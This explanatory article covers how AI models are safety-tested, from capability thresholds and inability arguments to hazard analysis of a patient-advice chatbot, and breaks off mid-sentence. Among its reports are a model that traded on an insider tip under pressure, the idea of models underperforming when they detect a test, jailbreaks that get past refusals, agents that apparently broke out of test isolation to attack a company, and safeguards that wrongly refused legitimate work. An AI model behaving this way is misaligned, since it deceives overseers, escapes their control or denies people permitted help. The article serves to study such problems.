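# Testing what an AI model can do and assuring that it is safe in use

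## What is tested and what the result is used to claim

AI safety evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems for their potential to cause harm. Most of it concerns general-purpose models, the large trained networks behind products such as ChatGPT, which can answer questions, write code and operate software. Developers test these models before release. Government institutes also test some of them, and hospitals, banks and software firms test the products they build on top of them.

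People call both capability evaluation and deployment assurance "safety testing", but they serve different purposes. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually at its best, regardless of how the model is later used. Deployment assurance is justified confidence that a particular application is acceptably safe for stated users, purposes and settings.

Suppose a biosecurity official wants to know whether a company's general model could help an unskilled person with dangerous laboratory work, such as growing a pathogen. A regional health service has built a chatbot on the same model and wants to know whether the chatbot can safely advise patients to call an ambulance, see a doctor that week, or rest at home. If the model knew no biology, it could not give the help that worries the official, but the chatbot would be unsafe for patients.

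### Model, application and deployment context

A model is the trained network by itself. An application is a product that someone builds by adding instructions, tools, filters, an interface and human procedures to the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, makes the same distinction but uses "system" for "application". It also defines a "deployment environment" as the use case together with its technical and institutional context. For the health service, the application is the chatbot with its medical instructions and any rule that forwards reports of chest pain to a nurse. The deployment environment includes the patients, their ages and languages, and whether a nurse is on duty at night.

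The layers between a model and its user can change test results. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the programming interface (API), which most testers use, and through the public ChatGPT website. They drew 401 questions from two benchmarks (fixed question sets with known answers), BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety. In each channel, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, collecting 4,812 responses in total.

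| Accuracy | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

These gaps are small, and the paper overstates one of them. It describes an odds ratio of 0.53 on SafetyBench as meaning that website answers are "roughly half as likely" to be correct, but the raw difference is 2.6 percentage points. The audit also left each channel's hidden instructions unchanged, so it can't show which added layer causes the difference. The reversal on SafetyBench still matters for predicting how a product will perform from tests of its model, because no fixed correction can convert an API score into a website score if the correction changes sign when search is switched on. A health service adds far more to a model than search, so larger gaps seem likely there,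 though this audit covered no such product.

For this reason, "the model scored X" is incomplete on its own, even as a measurement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list an "operational context" among the elements of any evaluation, which covers the access method, the settings, the auxiliary tools and the budget of text or queries. But *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most existing tests examine isolated prompts and responses, without the interface, the patterns of use or the user.

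### Capability, propensity and safeguards

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as capable of X if it would usually succeed at X when it tried. The condition "when it tried" matters because a model may fail a test for reasons other than inability. Its developer may have trained it to refuse the request, or the tester may have worded the prompt badly. Testers who want to find the limit of a model's ability therefore use elicitation, which means improving the prompts, supplying tools or training the model further until they believe they have seen its best performance.

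Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British government's testing body, described an early demonstration by the research group Apollo Research in which a language model managed the share portfolio of a fictional company. The researchers made it aware that insider trading is illegal, pressured it with messages about the company's poor finances, and had a fictional colleague pass on an insider tip. The model bought the shares 70% of the time. An exam on securities law would not have predicted this, since the model had been given the rule. The institute added that a single staged example cannot show how often this would happen in real use.

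Propensity also needs a different yardstick. In item response theory, the standard statistical account of test-taking, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. More ability never hurts. A tendency is different, because a task can punish too much of it as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves:

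P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and L and U are the lower and upper edges of the band that suits the task. The factor A rescales the curve so that its peak reaches 1, and an adjustment of the steepness keeps the chance near one half at the edges. If U goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the curve reduces to the ordinary capability curve. Caution in the patient chatbot would plausibly follow the two-sided curve, since the chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest if it has too little caution and sends everyone with a cold to the emergency department if it has too much.

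Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or weaken four tendencies in six families of language models, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on separate tasks, and tendency and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. The questions used for the estimates were made easy so that lack of ability would not affect the answers. It is less clear how well the method would describe a tendency that nobody had deliberately induced.

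*PropensityBench* (2025) reports that a model's general capability is "largely decoupled from its safety propensity", so greater ability does not by itself bring better behaviour. Tests of propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave, are still new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities, but its scoring rubrics and question banks for further tendencies are still in development.

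A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm, such as refusal training, an input filter or human review. A model may be able to explain a dangerous procedure but refuse to, so its ability and the strength of its refusals need separate tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates these tests by timing in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Maximal capability evaluations come before the developer adds safeguards and may use any available means, including further training. Safeguard evaluations come afterwards, and the taxonomy calls for new ones when the developer retrains the model, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system.

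A safeguard can also fail by being too strict. The glossary of a pilot report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts it as a guardrail violation when an application withholds permitted content, as well as when it releases prohibited content. A needless refusal does little harm to the official with the pathogen question, but it could seriously harm a man with chest pain who is told that the chatbot cannot discuss medical matters.

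### From a score to a verdict

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written patient cases, ten times each. The models had to sort every case into emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care, and two physicians determined the correct answers. The most accurate model, o1-mini, reached 74%. It is now an old model, but the study found no overall improvement with newer ones. This result is a measurement because it comes from named models, a defined task and a scoring rule, and somebody else could repeat the test.

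o1-mini's 74% accuracy does not show whether a chatbot that uses it would be safe for patients. Each model made 450 classifications, so o1-mini got about 117 wrong. Its accuracy would be the same whether those errors all recommended too much care, which would waste patients' time and fill waiting rooms, or too little, in which case some patients might die.

A verdict on safety needs a stated use, a stated harm and an acceptable level of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the health service expects 100,000 enquiries a month, that 2% of them come from people with a true emergency, and that the chatbot tells 3% of those people to stay at home. That makes 60 missed emergencies a month. If a nurse rings back every patient over 65 and catches half of the errors, 30 remain, although the model and its test score are unchanged. Somebody must decide whether 30 is tolerable, which depends partly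 on whether the patients would otherwise wait on an overloaded telephone line, search the web or do nothing.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combined probability and severity of a harm, and risk tolerance as the level of risk a person or organisation is willing to take on. A test can help estimate the probability, but people have to set the tolerance. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

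*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications, defines its safety score as the share of test prompts that get a safe response. It states that a poor score does not imply that an application is unsafe for deployment, that acceptable risk varies between organisations, sectors and uses, and that no formal guarantee of safety is possible. Deployment assurance consists largely of judging whether the risk is acceptable for a particular use and defending that judgement. One way to defend it is with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

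The laboratory question needs some of the same additions, although it looks more like pure measurement. Whether a model "could help" depends on a threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm with the model, and by which steps. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that safety tests measure proxies for the actual risk, since nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model is useful for it. A model that recites a protocol correctly may add nothing to what a search engine offers, or may be no use to someone with no laboratory experience. The laboratory question has a wider reach than the one about the patient chatbot, because a finding about the limit of what the model can do is relevant to every product built on it, not just to one chatbot in one health service.

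### Five methods and what they contribute

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute named four techniques for evaluating advanced AI: automated capability assessments, red-teaming, human uplift evaluations and agent evaluations. It presented the list as open-ended, and none of the four involves watching ordinary people use a finished product. A fifth method, field testing, does. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, includes it alongside model testing and red-teaming.

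- Automated capability assessment: a program puts a fixed set of questions or tasks to a model and scores the answers.
- Agent evaluation: a model uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal.
- Human uplift trial: an experiment compares how well people do a task with AI and without it.
- Red-teaming: people or programs deliberately search for ways to make a model or application fail.
- Field testing: observers study people who use an application in realistic or real conditions.

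The names of these tests are not used consistently. Red-teamers at the AI Safety Institute probe what a model can do and also try to break its safeguards, while NIST's red-teamers attack the guardrails of a finished application. A reader told that "the model passed red-teaming" therefore has to find out which kind of testing was done.

For the constructed example, the methods would contribute roughly this:

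| Method | Could the model help an unskilled person with dangerous laboratory work? | Is the chatbot safe for telling patients how urgently they need care? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability assessment | Whether the model answers expert questions about laboratory procedures | How often the chatbot picks the same urgency as physicians on written cases |
| Agent evaluation | Whether the model can plan and troubleshoot a long procedure with tools | Little, unless the chatbot also books appointments or reads medical records |
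| Human uplift trial | Whether novices with the model get further on a harmless stand-in task than novices with web search alone | Whether people choose the right level of care more often with the chatbot than without it |
| Red-teaming | Whether a determined user can get past the refusals | Which descriptions of symptoms draw dangerous advice |
| Field testing | Little before release, since nobody can responsibly stage real misuse | What patients type, what they leave out and what they do next |

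Uplift trials began in this field to study misuse, but the design works equally well for a benign service. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes such a trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three groups each had a language model to consult, and a control group did not. Participants worked through medical scenarios and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study scored the choices people made, which Kopka and colleagues could not measure with their 45 written cases.

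The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, does not certify that the systems it tests are safe. It wrote in 2024 that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", and that it is not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it tests. After a year in which the institute had evaluated 16 models, its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. If the health service advertised its chatbot as safe because the institute had tested the underlying model, it would be citing an endorsement that the institute does not give.

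## The case for finding a model's limits before release

People who want developers to test a model at its limits argue that somebody should know the worst thing it could do, or help a person do, while the developer can still withhold it. They want this known before anyone asks whether a product built on the model, such as a chatbot for patients, is safe, and they accept that such a test cannot certify the product. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, gave this view the form it still has. The paper defines extreme risks as those of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or of severe disruption to the social and political order.

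They observed that many governance efforts sorted AI by use, as the draft EU AI Act did with its list of "high-risk" applications. They argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could pose risks even in a domain that looks harmless. For example, users of a homework helper built on a model that can break into computer networks can still reach that model.

### Why start with the model

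A health service can list the hazards of its own chatbot, but the developer of a general model cannot do this for products that other firms have yet to invent. Users also find new prompts and tools after release, and models gain abilities that their developers did not aim for. Developers can instead test for dangerous abilities directly, which does not require them to guess how the model will be used.

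Some releases are also permanent. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, it cannot take them back, because anyone may have copied them. If it runs the model on its own servers instead, it can add a filter overnight or switch the model off. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on its members' practice, treats the ability to change a deployment quickly as a reason to gather some evidence after release, but mainly for harms that grow gradually. A thief could also steal the weights before training ends. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests at regular intervals during training, and tests on weaker earlier models before training starts.

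Airlines became safer partly by investigating crashes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that this kind of learning may fail where a harm could be irreversible or global, as with an AI-enabled biological weapon. Ten years without a catastrophe would also be little evidence that the risk is very low. That would happen about 90% of the time if the risk were 1% a year, and 99.9% of the time if the risk were a hundred times lower, at 0.01%.

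Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself applies them harmfully, however unlikely either may be. They asked for separate tests of propensity, and they did not cover the harm a model does by performing an important task badly. Wrong advice from the patient chatbot is that kind of harm, so even in the founding paper they never claimed that tests for dangerous abilities would settle whether the chatbot is safe.

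### From a threat to a safeguard

The procedure starts with a threat model, which for the biosecurity official might describe an attacker without laboratory training who wants to grow a known pathogen. Specialists then look for the step most likely to stop that person, which the Forum calls a bottleneck. Hands-on laboratory skill is one of the Forum's examples.

Testers next check whether the model removes the bottleneck. They might ask it to work out why an experiment failed, and compare its answers with those of trained professionals. The prompts should resemble what the attacker would type. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking these prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. Developers also keep versions of a model that rarely refuse, because an attacker could get the same answers with a common jailbreak (a prompt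 that gets round refusals) or a little further training.

Developers use capability thresholds to make decisions based on test results. They state in advance what level of ability would be intolerable without stronger protection. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, lack of expertise still limits what the novice can do. The Forum acknowledges that this approach assumes people well below expert level pose too little risk to matter.

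Stelling and colleagues describe an if-then rule in which the developer must apply a given level of protection if a model reaches a given threshold of danger. If the developer cannot provide that protection, it should pause development or deployment until it can. Stelling and colleagues also want the threshold to include a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly.

Companies have made only loose commitments to this scheme. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may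 do more in practice than it promises, but outsiders cannot hold it to a threshold it has not defined.

### Quick tests first

Full testing of every model would take too long, so developers usually begin with what the Forum calls a relative capability assessment. They use standard benchmarks to compare the new model with one they have already assessed, which takes days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, concludes that the new model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released. Any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. Danger can also build up through a series of small improvements, each of which looks acceptable next to the one before. Many developers therefore test more fully once models have improved by a set amount or a set period has passed.

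A bottleneck assessment, the targeted test described above, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. It can wrongly clear a model if the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. A model that is poor at devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that the test would clear individually, using one for ideas and the other for practical details.

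Threat simulations cover more of the attack. They include uplift trials on a harmless version of the laboratory work and tests in which a model attacks a practice network on its own. The Forum considers these the most direct measure of risk that is widely available, but they may exaggerate the danger because the organisers supply the goal, the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The simulations may also miss a real effect when they have few participants.

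The AI Security Institute tests models in similar stages. Automated tests take a few days, tests with manual prompting and some expert probing take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks. A worrying result at one stage triggers the next. The weakness of this approach is that a false negative in the quicker tests prevents the more thorough ones from being run, which the institute lists among its open questions.

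The Frontier Model Forum uses maximal capability evaluations to determine which protections a model needs, and safeguard evaluations to decide whether the product can be released with those protections in place. Even a maximal test should assume a particular attacker, such as someone who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power to retrain the model. An attacker with unlimited resources would need little help from the model.

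### The inability argument

A low enough result supports an inability argument: the model is safe from a given misuse because it cannot do the harmful thing even when helped to do its best. The argument has a simple structure. Let T be the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious, and M the best performance that testers obtained. Let e be the ability they failed to bring out, and g the ability that later tools, prompts or training will add. The argument works if

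M + e + g < T

If the sum is below T, the result applies to every deployment, including a stolen copy and products that nobody has thought of yet, so no one has to predict the users or trust a filter. It covers only the harm that T was set for, though, and not, for instance, bad medical advice. If the sum exceeds T, the result doesn't show whether a particular deployment is safe. A product with strong filters and vetted users might be safe, while an unprotected copy of the same model might not be.

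The inequality depends on elicitation having been thorough, so that e is small, and on later tools or training not raising the ceiling past the safety margin, so that g is small as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that danger begins at 60 points and the model scores 30. If better prompting would have added 15 points and next year's tools add another 20, the ceiling is 65 and the argument fails.

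Both e and g are hard to bound. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could. A model that detects a test and underperforms would make e larger still. g is hard to bound because abilities can stay hidden after release. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had been available for many months when researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. The Forum recommends leaving room for such improvements, or giving test results an expiry date. An expiry date makes sense for a hosted model, which the company can test again and restrict, but for published weights g has to cover everything that anyone will ever do with them.

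One success in a test proves an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but many failures do not prove inability. In December 2026 Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported on a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute had spent five months building. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with its public guardrails removed, and the institute still described the results as a minimum.

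Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error in the test placed the models further inside the network than the institute intended, though without login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack path. A real attacker would also have to get into the network and outpace any security team watching it.

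### When models cross the thresholds

For the most capable models of 2026, inability arguments have begun to fail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the company's safeguards to levels of ability and has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

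In August 2026, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level, though it had not yet shown that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day Astra was released, confirmed it as the company's first model to reach Critical. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool use among the added restrictions. OpenAI planned to open the advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first, and to defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

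Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

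Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same finding, largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. The reasoning is sensible, but it means that the uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 also applies to Opus 5.5.

In November Anthropic again placed a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the evidence. In one trial, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and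 the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

Thezvi agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because if T has no stated value, the developer decides the threshold after seeing the score. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI's latest ratings, from 17 November, put both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, up from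 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model defeated a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. A Critical rating thus draws on several kinds of evidence, and a model can receive one without having defeated every target in testing.

### What has to carry the argument next

When a developer cannot argue that a model is unable to do harm, the case for its safety has to rest on safeguards and conditions of use. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 for general use with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and gives direct access to the more permissive Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. The result of testing the most the model can do applies to both, so any difference in their safety has to come from the restrictions and from who is using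 them.

GPT-6.2 Astra is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, but Infobae reports that it is less useful for permitted security work because OpenAI tightened its default limits. Those limits need testing too. In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so much of the protection has to come from the filters around it.

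Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. This finding is useful but, as with a failed attempt to elicit an ability, a more persistent attacker might succeed where the testers did not. Shevlane and colleagues had expected that a highly capable model would need very strong controls against misuse and strong assurance that it behaves as intended. They proposed that developers start with a small deployment and widen access as evidence of safety builds up, while monitoring the model throughout and keeping the option to withdraw it.

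## The case for judging safety in a particular use

Some researchers think safety has always depended mostly on safeguards and conditions of use, even when developers could still argue that a model was safe because it lacked dangerous capabilities. In their view, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without first specifying who will use it, for what purpose and in what setting. They would start an assessment with the use and then examine the model.

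### The phishing email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the attacker has no reason to show that page to the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing.

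The phishing attack differs from a jailbreak, which the developer may be able to fix. The attacker does not have to get around a refusal, and training the model further would not solve the problem, because the information that makes the request harmful is not in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of what an attacker would ask while obtaining materials and culturing cells concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never assist an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Research they cite found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

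They therefore want the main defences against misuse to sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of queries an account has made, which together reveal much more about its purpose than any single query.

Missing context can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines.

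Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them, and the same goes for reciting memorised copyrighted text. They first listed intimate images made without consent as well, but dropped them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has agreed. They still considered a blanket refusal to produce nudes worthwhile, since it hinders legitimate users far less than a refusal to write emails. But if a refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context, then where to put a safeguard depends on the burdens of each option, and no general principle settles it.

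The essay also leaves out harm to people who rely too much on wrong medical or legal advice, and says that studying models makes sense for such cases. The phishing argument therefore cannot show that the health service should start from how patients use its chatbot. Safety engineering offers stronger reasons for starting there.

### What remains in dispute

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment around it. He argued that finding the best place takes judgement and that blanket statements ruling out either do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that red-teaming and training models to behave well have some use, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, though three disagreements remain.

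One objection concerns models that do harm when no user wants it. Readers of the newsletter argued that such behaviour would be a property of the model, and the attack on Hugging Face now looks like an example. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated. No malicious user was hiding a purpose from them. Anyone who builds a product on a model with that tendency needs to know about it, whatever the product is for.

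Judging safety in a particular use also depends on whether somebody can supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identity or institutional affiliation, which is harder to fake than a story typed into a prompt. Anthropic's vetting of customers for Mythos 5.1 follows a similar idea, and a check like this might have let Hugging Face's staff analyse their logs. It would help less against phishing, since a verified marketing employee can still lie about where a link leads. It also wouldn't restrict the use of published weights, which anyone can run without an account.

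People also disagree about how much protection outside defences can provide. Email scanners have had a couple of decades to improve, but no comparable system detects a person growing a pathogen in a private laboratory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later paper defending the same outlook, argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. That is a good reason to build other defences, but a weaker reason to stop restricting access before they exist.

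Narayanan and Kapoor still want models tested for dangerous abilities. They would use red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They would have outsiders lead it because a developer has an incentive not to find out how dangerous its own model is. If it builds the strongest possible hacking tool from the model, it may learn that the model is dangerous and have no way to prevent its misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the previous section's approach mainly about what a good test result would prove.

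### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name the two traditions in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. "Upstream" safety is the work developers of general models do on their models' abilities. "Downstream" safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. It began around 1950 with space flight and military equipment.

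| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| What risk is | A level of ability and what it could do to society if unchecked | The chance and severity of harm, traditionally physical, in a particular setting |
| How people find it | Benchmarks, red-teaming and other tests of the model, repeated as it changes | Naming the hazards in that setting, then tracing their causes and effects |
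| How people control it | Improving the model, filtering its inputs, monitoring its use | Designing the system so that no single failure causes harm, with backups of different kinds and very reliable critical parts |

A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force and check the control software closely. In a factory, maintenance staff are probably most at risk, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near. An engineer who tested only the robot would not know which control matters more.

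Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing its final use. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a car maker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in another arrangement. One of them had advised on the motor, and they found it harder to cover every arrangement than to analyse one actual car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

They do not call the capability thresholds of AI companies hazards, because a model that can gather computing power and run copies of itself might do so for a harmless purpose, such as searching for signs of cancer or producing pictures of cats. They compare such abilities to an aircraft engine bursting and cutting the power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, a failure that engineers consider separately because its effects are so wide.

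McDermid and colleagues still want model developers to pass information to the organisations that use their models. If developers report that a model does worse on material unlike its training data, a self-driving car maker can ask whether road signs differ between France and Germany in ways that matter. The health service could ask whether a model trained largely on American text might give a British patient the wrong emergency number. McDermid and colleagues also sketch a modular safety case that would hold evidence from both developers and users.

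### The charge that AI firms have weakened safety methods

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for keeping the words of safety engineering while replacing its methods with weaker ones. Their main concern is military use, including models that help to select targets.

Part of the criticism is about who sets the limits on risk. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. In his account, technologists measure the risk and a democratic society decides how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much of it is tolerable.

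They also object to how companies use the terms. A safety case should show that a system meets a limit set beforehand, but Google DeepMind's framework described a robustness target based on a safety case, which reverses the order. Companies use red-teaming in place of systematic searches for hazards, and general benchmarks in place of requirements specific to an application. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify particular aircraft designs rather than testing vehicles in general.

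Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a milder version of the complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. A developer that declares a finished model safe to deploy because tests found no serious problem has skipped most of that work.

The best answer to Khlaaf and Myers West is the earlier point that the developer of a general model cannot list the hazards of products that nobody has built yet. McDermid and colleagues themselves ask how downstream methods can be applied to general-purpose AI, which they say established analysis cannot handle. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not work well for it either. On this view, capability tests fill a gap left by the older methods, and Khlaaf and Myers West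 allow that adding systematic safety thinking to these tests can be constructive.

But this answer does not justify vague limits, because a developer can say how many deaths it would tolerate without knowing every product that others will build. Stelling and colleagues found that companies hardly ever define their tolerance. The answer also no longer applies once a firm builds the model into a targeting system or a service for patients, because the use is then known. A supplier who then offers benchmark scores in place of a hazard analysis is doing what Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

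### A hazard analysis of the patient chatbot

The health service knows what its chatbot is for, so it can use the downstream method. A hazard is a situation in the application that could lead to harm. For this chatbot there are at least three:

- A patient with an emergency stays at home.
- A patient takes a medicine or a dose that is dangerous for them.
- So many people with minor complaints go to the emergency department that others wait too long.

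Engineers first try to remove a hazard altogether. The service could largely remove the second hazard by blocking all advice about doses and sending those questions to a pharmacist. It cannot remove the first as long as the chatbot advises people how urgently they need care, so it has to make that hazard less likely or less harmful.

The next step is to ask how the advice could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which McDermid and colleagues describe, analysts apply a list of prompts, such as "not provided when intended" or "too much", to each function of a system. The table below adapts those prompts to the chatbot and adds the case in which the patient misreads good advice. The causes are invented but plausible.

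| What goes wrong | Cause in the model | Cause in the interface | Cause in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice omitted: the chatbot explains chest pain but never says to call an ambulance | It answers the literal question and stops | A length limit cuts off the last line | The patient closes the chat too early |
| Advice wrongly given: it tells a man with a heart attack to rest | It takes the symptoms for indigestion | It drops an earlier message about pain in his arm | He never mentions his arm |
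| Advice excessive: it sends people with colds to hospital | Its training made it too cautious | A rule reacts to any use of the word "chest" | The patient exaggerates to get an earlier appointment |
| Advice misread: it says "urgent care" and the patient waits two days | It uses vague terms | The warning appears below the visible part of the screen | The patient is in pain or reads the language poorly |

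Only one of the three columns lists causes related to the model. If a man forgot to mention his arm, a better model might ask about it and so still understand him, but it could not move a warning higher on the screen.

A fault tree works in the other direction, from the hazard down to the combinations of failures that produce it. Suppose that a patient with an emergency stays at home if the chatbot gives the wrong advice and a second check fails to catch it:

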